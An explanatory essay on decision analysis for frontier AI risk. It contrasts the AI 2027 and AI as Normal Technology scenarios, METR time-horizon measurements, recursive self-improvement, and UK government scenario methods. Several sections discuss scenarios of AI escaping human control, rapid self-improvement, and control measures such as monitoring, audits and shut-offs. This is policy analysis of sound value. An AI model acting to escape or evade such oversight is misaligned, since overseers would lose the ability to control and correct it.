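# Decision analysis of frontier AI risk when scenarios of AI progress share no model

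## What does it mean for scenarios of AI progress to share no model?

Decision analysis is the study of how to choose between options when their results are uncertain. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the largest language models. The companies that build these systems and the governments that oversee them have to weigh the benefits of the next system against the harm it could do, which ranges from help with cyberattacks to humans losing control of AI. The size of that harm depends on how AI develops over the coming years. Nobody knows how it will, so people work from scenarios, which are descriptions of ways AI could develop. The best-known scenarios attribute AI's development to different causes and measure it in different quantities, so no single calculation covers them all.

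### Scenarios, forecasts and models

Climate researchers have long worked with scenarios, and their definitions also apply to AI. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel on climate change, defines a scenario as a plausible and consistent picture of a possible future, with no likelihood attached. The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* treats a description of the future as a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". AI forecasters usually go further and give a number, such as a 30 per cent chance of some event by 2030. Writers on AI also distinguish scenarios from forecasts less strictly than the IPCC does, since some attach probabilities to their scenarios while others decline to.

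A model is an account of the causes behind a scenario or forecast, including which quantities matter and how strongly each affects the others. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a very simple one in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on computing grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what each unit of computing can achieve. Multiplying the three gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". One scenario based on this model is that the trends hold for ten years and effective compute grows by a factor of ten billion. Adding a probability that the trends will hold would make this scenario a forecast.

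The same model yields other scenarios. If spending stopped growing, better chips and algorithms alone would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. Changing one setting turns one of these futures into the other, so they share a model. Scenarios share no model when they contain different variables or different causes, and no choice of settings turns one into the other.

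### Different outcomes and different causes

Some scenarios are distinct only because their outcomes cannot occur together. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Progress cannot stall and accelerate over the same years. But all four futures lie on one scale of capability, so an analyst who wants probabilities needs to estimate only how capable AI will be in 2030. Each new measurement of capability raises the probability of some of the four and lowers that of others.

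Scenarios with different variables are harder to handle. In one invented scenario, AI takes over the work of AI researchers, and the danger grows with the speed of research. In a second, the danger depends on how many hospitals, banks and power companies hand decisions to AI and how carefully they do it, a process that takes decades whatever happens in AI laboratories. If a reliable study found that AI research was running at twice its former speed, the estimate of danger in the first scenario would rise. The estimate in the second would not change, because that scenario has no variable for research speed. The study would not be evidence against the second scenario either, since research can speed up while hospitals change slowly. Both scenarios could come true together, so an analyst who splits 100 per cent between them is wrongly treating them as mutually exclusive.

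*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are the best-known real pair of scenarios that come close to sharing no model. In *AI 2027*, AI systems automate AI research within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that institutions will absorb AI at their own slower pace.

### The parts of a decision

*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lays out a decision as a table. Each row is an option. Each column is a state of the world, which is one way that things outside the chooser's control could turn out, and the columns together must cover every possibility. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state. In roulette, the options are the bets and the states are the slots where the ball can land.

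The chooser then needs a probability for each state and a value for each outcome. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of its state and adding up the results. On a wheel with 37 slots, a one-dollar bet on thirteen wins 35 dollars with probability 1/37 and loses the dollar with probability 36/37:

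35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37 = −1/37

The bet loses about 2.7 cents on average. Keeping the dollar has an expected value of zero, so it is the better choice under this rule. Other rules don't use probabilities. One example is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Helgeson mentions that decision theorists also draw on their mathematics to advise setting up the table so that the states do not depend on the options. A gambler's bet meets this condition because it does not affect where the ball lands. But a large AI company's decision to train a more powerful system can push its rivals to hurry, and so change the probabilities of the scenarios the company is using as columns.

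### Why the probabilities need a partition

An analyst with several scenarios usually wants one overall probability of harm. The law of total probability supplies it:

P(harm) = sum of P(scenario) × P(harm given scenario)

Each term is the probability that a scenario and the harm occur together. The terms add up to the right total only if every possible future belongs to exactly one scenario. A list with that property, like the slots of a roulette wheel, is called a partition.

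Suppose the harm has a 10 per cent chance in every possible future, so the correct answer is 10 per cent. One analyst uses two scenarios with a probability of 0.6 each, which cover all futures but overlap. Another uses two scenarios with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which do not overlap but leave out futures with a combined probability of 0.2.

Overlap: 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.12

Omission: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.08

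The analyst whose scenarios overlap may notice that the weights add up to 1.2 and shrink them to 0.5 each. The weights then add up to 1, but the resulting probability of harm can still be wrong. Suppose the harm has a 30 per cent chance where both scenarios hold, which is a fifth of all futures, and a 5 per cent chance everywhere else. The true probability is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05, again 10 per cent. Within each scenario the chance is 13.3 per cent, so the shrunken weights also give 13.3 per cent. This is a third too high because the futures where both scenarios hold carry twice the weight of the others. An analyst whose scenarios omit some futures can add one called "anything else", but then has to estimate the harm in futures that nobody has described.

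Published lists of AI futures often have this defect, sometimes by design. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, by which they mean AI more capable than large organisations of people. The routes are more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. They expect progress on several routes at once, with gains on one speeding up the others. The four routes make a sensible research agenda but are unsuitable as inputs to the formula.

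A partition can be very coarse. Helgeson discusses a stylised study of Boston's water supply that splits all future climates in two: those in which the present reservoirs would meet a target of 95 per cent reliability, and those too dry for them to meet it. Each half contains very different conditions, but the split may be enough for deciding whether to expand the reservoirs. The researchers could draw the dividing line because they had one model that gave the system's reliability for any combination of rainfall and temperature. For AI, an analyst can easily write down "a serious accident happens" and "no serious accident happens", which is a valid partition. But without a shared model, the analyst has no common set of variables for working out which futures fall on which side.

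### Deep uncertainty

Roulette players face ordinary risk, in which they know the possible results and the probability of each. If someone has tampered with the wheel, the players still know the 37 slots but no longer know the probabilities. They could estimate the probabilities by watching a few thousand spins or, as some decision theorists propose, work with a set of possible probabilities.

Deep uncertainty goes further. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how the main forces in a system interact, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. Players in this position would disagree about whether the ball decides the payout at all, and more spins would not settle the dispute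 because they would also disagree about what the spins are evidence of. Helgeson's definition also includes uncertainty about which actions will be available. This applies to AI because a government that waits two years to act may lose some of its options.

Over twenty-five years, the IPCC has drawn increasingly on this way of thinking so that it could use findings that matter for policy even when scientists have low confidence in them (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*).

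Some routes of AI progress are harder to forecast than others. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence, and they think forecasters can fit a model to past data for only one of them, the growth of computing power, data and model size. They see no historical precedent to fit a model to for AI that improves AI.

### Time horizon

Many scenarios of AI progress rely on a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed it at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and had each AI system attempt each task about eight times. Then they fitted a curve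 for each system:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that equals one half when its input is zero. The input is zero when t equals h, so h is the time horizon. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Over those years it doubled about every seven months.

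The time horizon has since grown faster. In January 2026 one of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that it had increased about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with about 2.4-fold if it had doubled every seven months. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the faster growth lasts, it will reach that length sooner. Meanwhile, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research have become harder to measure.

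METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon of 110 minutes measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system works alone, and that AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies widely between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but it succeeded every time at a third of the tasks of about that length and failed every time at another third. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

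The tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR warns that most jobs do not. Two people can therefore accept the same horizon and draw different conclusions. One expects a system with a one-month horizon to run research projects, while the other barely changes their forecast because they think most work depends on other people and on knowledge that no task description contains.

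### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors, which then do the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reported that Anthropic was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

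AI can speed up research without causing runaway progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the dividing line at a reproduction number of 1, much as epidemiologists do for a disease. The number compares how much further progress an improvement makes possible with how much harder progress becomes. In a simplified version, if every gain leads to a further gain half its size, the gains shrink toward zero and add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. If every further gain is nine tenths the size of the last, the total is 10. Above 1, the gains keep growing until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. Two people who estimate the number at 0.9 and 1.1 therefore nearly agree about the present but expect very different futures.

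The evidence that could narrow the range is hard to get. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the group behind *AI 2027*, METR recently estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible readings. Even if progress is twice as fast, the reproduction number could be above or below 1.

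### Who needs an answer

A company faces this problem whenever it decides whether to train a larger system or release a finished one. Anthropic has said that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, as Scientific American reported. The effect of a pause depends on the scenario. Six months without a new model could give safety researchers time they badly need if AI is close to improving itself, but would do little if the danger lies in careless use by hospitals and banks.

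Governments have to choose between regulating early, which would hold back some useful products, and waiting for evidence that may come too late. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* gives officials five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, but a ministry can adopt only one policy at a time.

Both of them ask forecasters for a single number. Genewein and colleagues caution that when growth compounds, the mean or median forecast may be of little help in a decision, because different growth rates lead to vastly different outcomes. In their model, effective compute rises about ten million times in a decade if it grows fivefold a year, and about ten trillion times if it grows twentyfold. A forecast can also depend on the choice it is meant to inform. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI systems that outperform the best human AI researchers to arrive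 in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Slowing development is one of the options being considered, so a government or company cannot treat 2027 as a fixed date.

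## Why can AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology not simply be averaged?

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI systems that take over their own development and far surpass humans before the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its large effects to take decades. Neither account gives officials any reason to plan for a future halfway between the two, in which AI transforms society in, say, twenty years.

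### How AI 2027 gets to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which builds the world's largest data centres and uses its AI systems to develop better AI. AI first takes on programming, writing more and more of the code for the company's experiments until the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group behind the scenario now calls such an AI an Automated Coder. People still choose the experiments and judge the results. Once AI can do this too, the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher, which means it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. These AI researchers build better ones, and the scenario goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

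A calculation with invented numbers shows why the authors expect most of the acceleration to come late. Suppose that coding is half the work of AI research, and that AI does it 20 times faster while the other half takes as long as before. Research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/20) ≈ 1.9

If AI does all of the research work 20 times faster, research speeds up by a factor of 20. As long as people do a large part of the work, their pace limits the overall speedup.

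*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, argues that the adopters that matter in this chain are AI companies, the government and the military. Hospitals and factories matter little to it. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest systems in their own work. Once they have superintelligence, they can use it against obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

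AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and rewritten the same way. It draws on trends, about 25 tabletop exercises (simulations in which people play the companies and governments) and comments from more than 100 people. The race to build AI continues in the ending written first and slows down in a more hopeful one written afterwards. This method gives a detailed, coherent story, but each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so the whole story is much less likely than any single step in it.

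*AI 2027* is named after the year its authors considered most likely, but their median dates were later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement that both sides signed in November 2025, gives their medians when *AI 2027* was published for AI that can do virtually everything humans can: 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The most likely year can be far from the median. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, earlier years 10 per cent in total, and spreads the other 70 per cent thinly over later decades, 2027 is the most likely single year even though the event will probably happen later.

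### The AI Futures Model

Around the end of 2025 the group published the AI Futures Model, which, unlike a story, shows how its dates would move if one assumption changed. It estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would need and when a company will have that much. The group originally set this requirement by judging how long a time horizon an Automated Coder must have and extending METR's trend to that length.

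Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements, after which Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4. Another part came from Kokotajlo's judgement, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, that an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year rather than three, measured at 80 per cent success. If the doubling time is constant, cutting the required horizon to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months.

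The group came to regard this method as weak. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two methods, one based on revenue and the other, which they prefer, based on coding uplift. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they subtract 1, estimate how fast the remainder doubles and extend that trend to the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. With each doubling of the remainder, an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5.

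In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, still gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027 because METR had estimated that the speed-up from AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. That is a large revision to base on an estimate with such a wide plausible range.

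### How AI as Normal Technology gets to slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the idea that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so a new capability changes little until someone has turned it into a product and others have learned to use it. They divide this path into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates these stages with software. Large language models are a method, and a code editor built on them is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters, and adaptation could mean extremely personalized software.

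In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed is limited at every stage of AI progress. Progress in methods is slowed because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor intend their conclusions to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

Products take longer to develop where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand testing on the road in each round. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this loop in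 every industry, or even in every company.

Early adopters need time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Adaptation is slower still, because organisations and laws have to change. Electric power did little for measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained from electricity when their owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Where lives are at stake, regulators and users have good reason to be slow. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors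 had already made.

Faster progress in AI does not remove these limits. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many of them lie outside the AI system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. They describe the resulting slow change as their median outcome and give no probabilities for it.

### What goes wrong in a mixture

In reply to the many readers who have looked for a position between the two accounts, Narayanan and Kapoor say that each is a coherent view of how technology affects society, and that combining parts of both risks "an internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

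A comparison of the variables shows where the two accounts differ.

| Variable | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Drives every later step | Needed for large effects, but seldom the main obstacle |
| Speed of AI research | Feeds back into capability and sets the date of superintelligence | May rise, but does not shorten the later stages |
| Adoption | Counts mainly in AI companies, government and the military | Counts in every sector, each at its own pace |
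| Regulation, habits and the need for real-world experiments | Superintelligence can overcome much of this | People and institutions have to change it |
| Redesign of organisations | Plays little part | Causes much of the delay |

Both accounts include capability, adoption and regulation, and an analyst could easily average two predictions of a test score. But only *AI 2027* includes an effect of capability on outside obstacles. A larger model could include a setting for the strength of this effect, with zero for *AI as Normal Technology* and a high value for *AI 2027*, but nobody has data from which to choose the setting. A middle setting also need not produce a middle outcome, because small differences in a feedback loop can determine whether growth fades or keeps accelerating.

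Averaging the dates doesn't help either. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what comes after the period they describe. The AI Futures Project guesses that they may have 50 to 100 years in mind, based on the pair's comparison with the time between industrialisation and electrification. Averaging 2 years with 75, the midpoint of that range, gives 38.5 years, or about 2063, when nothing in either account happens.

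Some mixtures of the two views are consistent, however. Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about the economy and about safety. They expect economic effects to be slow because adoption is slow, and they expect AI to be safe enough because people can control AI systems without first perfecting the systems' goals. They accept that a reader can believe either argument and doubt the other.

The journalist Derek Thompson combines parts of both views. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), he agrees with them about jobs but fears that AI will soon help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons. These beliefs are compatible because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But the timetable of *AI 2027* is incompatible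 with their confidence that organisations will try out each system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, because it leaves very little time for those trials.

### The reply from the AI 2027 side

The AI Futures Project replied in the summer of 2025 that hospitals buying sepsis predictors are among the most cautious users of AI, while the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Both figures can be right, since "clinical decisions" covers much more than diagnosis, but neither measures how often the answer changed a patient's treatment.

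The AI 2027 side responds to the example of self-driving cars by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Self-driving cars took decades because AI learned less from each hour of driving than a human does, and the AI 2027 side sees no reason why that should last. This is a good answer to the claim that learning must be slow, but a weaker one where people need proof of safety, because even a car that learns quickly has to drive a great many miles before a regulator knows how often it crashes.

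The dispute over control depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, and would put the main defences outside the AI system, such as mail filters and secure browsers to protect against fraudulent emails. The AI Futures Project agrees that such measures are valuable while AI is close to human level. For more capable AI, it compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which needs good computer security but also has to make sure that its own staff are not working for the enemy. The corresponding task for AI is alignment, which means training AI systems to act as people intend.

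The two sides also disagree about whether probabilities should guide decisions. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research could show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They put catastrophic misalignment in the same category. They reject expected-value calculations for AI risk because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from, and forecasters' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

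The AI Futures Project objects that estimates of the risk of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor count as non-speculative, also vary widely. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent and another quarter put it above 40 per cent. The group adds that in early 2020 many people thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for. It rightly concludes that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if a situation were safe, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend ignoring the risk. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies turn out to be wrong.

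### Restricting access or building resilience

Some policies pass that test, such as funding for research on AI risks, early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Others help in one future and do damage in the other. One example is nonproliferation, which in "AI as Normal Technology" means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could control chip exports, require licences or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If superintelligence is coming, these limits are appealing because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

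Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limits would make a world of normal technology more dangerous. Fewer companies would supply the models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product built on that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. They would also encourage competition through open models, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

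A compromise on open models could fail under both views. Suppose a government allows developers to publish every second advanced model. If the danger is an AI that nobody can control, one published model may be enough to cause it. If the danger is a market with too few suppliers, half of the restriction is still in place. Compromise works better for research budgets, which governments can divide between people with different views.

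In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restriction gains little time because open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. To hold capabilities back for longer, governments would have to control which models companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. But the value of a few months depends on the scenario. *AI 2027* goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, so a four-month delay would cover a third of the most dangerous period. If adoption takes decades, the same delay would make hardly any difference.

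Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience has its own weakness, because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together, and the US government is not good at organising that. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as audit requirements.

### What both sides signed

The joint statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of AI 2027 signed it, as did Narayanan and Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology.

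Their 11 points of agreement depend on the idea of strong AGI, by which they mean AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and cooperate at least as well as top humans. All five agreed that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, but that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They thought AI systems could outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but might not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website by the end of 2029.

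This nearly gives analysts a partition. Either someone develops and deploys strong AGI by 2035 or nobody does, and both sides roughly agree on what each case would be like over that period. But the line between the cases is blurred. In Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team adds that AI may stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and don't think a company could create it in a laboratory. The two sides also still disagree widely about how likely each case is.

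The signatories also agreed on much of policy. They consider alignment unsolved, and they oppose letting current AI autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They all think rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

In November 2025 all five thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but that shared expectation has since become less secure. The *AI 2027* side now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and if one arrives then, strong AGI could follow within a year or two.

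Kapoor and Narayanan have also changed their emphasis. In 2025 they barely discussed recursive self-improvement and thought the field was nowhere close to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a research organisation called STABL, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace will depend more on human and organisational change.

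Kapoor and colleagues chart views of AI on two axes, which show how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. People who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles are high on the first axis and low on the second, and people who want to preserve existing institutions are the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both. Averaging the two opposed groups would instead give a middling position on both axes.

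AI as Normal Technology accepts that AI may speed up drug discovery and that clinical trials will still take years. It also discusses how regulators could make trials faster. Because policy can reduce such obstacles, the paper's view allows for faster change than the history of electricity suggests.

### How the accounts have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. In February 2026 they found progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July put it at about 75 per cent. The results varied widely by measure. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, they had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about 20 billion dollars, slightly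 more than the predicted 18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, including that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

*AI 2027* came out 21 months before the start of 2027, when the rise to superintelligence begins in its scenario, and 33 months before the end of that year.

At 65 per cent: 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months

This puts the rise between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75 per cent, the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so in February they set their own range later, at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

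An average pace also hides the measure that matters most to AI 2027, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February this measure was behind the scenario, mainly because its authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. By November they thought it was ahead. The graded predictions also all concern the period before AI takes over AI research, when AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology expect much the same things.

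Nobody can work out a similar percentage for *AI as Normal Technology*, because it contains few predictions with numbers and dates. It does predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. Forecasting tournaments that include AI systems can test this directly.

*AI as Normal Technology* claims that AI is less reliable than its test results suggest, and this has held up fairly well. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such work and on tasks with answers that are easy to check. They plan to repeat the test with newer systems, and may need to do so often. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January 2026 that the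 longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Because the time horizon requires success only half the time, it can grow quickly while a system remains too unreliable for many jobs.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. This fits the distinction *AI as Normal Technology* draws between methods and products, but also shows that a single product change can quickly remove an obstacle to adoption. By May 2026 the US economy was growing at an average rate, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and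 employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

Nearly all of this evidence fits both accounts. Rapid gains on benchmarks fit *AI as Normal Technology* because products and organisations can lag behind. High revenue fits it too, because customers can pay for useful AI long before they reorganise their work around it. Ordinary growth and employment fit *AI 2027*, in which AI remains a normal technology until it is close to strong AGI. After the disappointing release of GPT-5, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither that release nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's mind about their view.

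Other results would be much harder to reconcile with one of the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. They also think recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong. For *AI 2027*, the hardest result to explain would be if a company handed all its research to AI and then made progress only slightly faster than before.

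## How do governments use scenarios that carry no probabilities?

Officials can test a policy without knowing which future is likely. They describe several futures, ask how the policy would fare in each, and change it where it fails. The UK government has done this for AI twice and published its method both times.

### How the UK chose its first five scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises UK ministers, made its first set of AI scenarios in a hurry in 2023, for an international summit on AI safety that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team listed 27 important and uncertain questions about AI and grouped them into five broad uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and international cooperation. For each one, they wrote down two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

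The team cut the 32 to 13 with general morphological analysis, a technique that compares outcomes and discards combinations that do not fit together. Experts then voted on the 13, and the team kept five that seemed diverse and interesting enough. More than 70 experts contributed to the whole project.

A smaller, invented example shows how the check works. Suppose an analyst asks whether AI will be strong or weak, whether many or few firms will adopt it, and whether job losses will be heavy or light, which gives eight combinations. The analyst decides that heavy job losses cannot occur if few firms adopt AI, which removes two combinations. Heavy losses also seem impossible if AI is weak, which removes one more. The five that remain are the four with light losses and the one with strong AI, many adopters and heavy losses.

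Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of all combinations, or 8 of the UK's 32. Although the method uses no numbers, an analyst who discards a combination as implausible is treating its probability as close to zero.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same technique on nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations. CFG says it ruled out any future in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless governments have agreed to coordinate. These two conditions contradict each other if the developer in front is American. But a Chinese developer with a year's lead would satisfy both, so the rule also removes a future that Western governments might want to consider.

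CFG also left out scenarios in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It found this combination plausible but judged that futures with misuse matter more for policy. A government that tests a ban on such models against CFG's scenarios will therefore see the harm the ban would prevent more clearly than the benefits it would give up.

### The June 2026 update

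The UK government replaced its scenarios in June 2026 because AI had advanced so much since 2023. The new set treats job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, and scores each outcome from 1 to 5. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than in mid-2026.

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
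|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slowed | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slowed | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continued | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continued | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Taken off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

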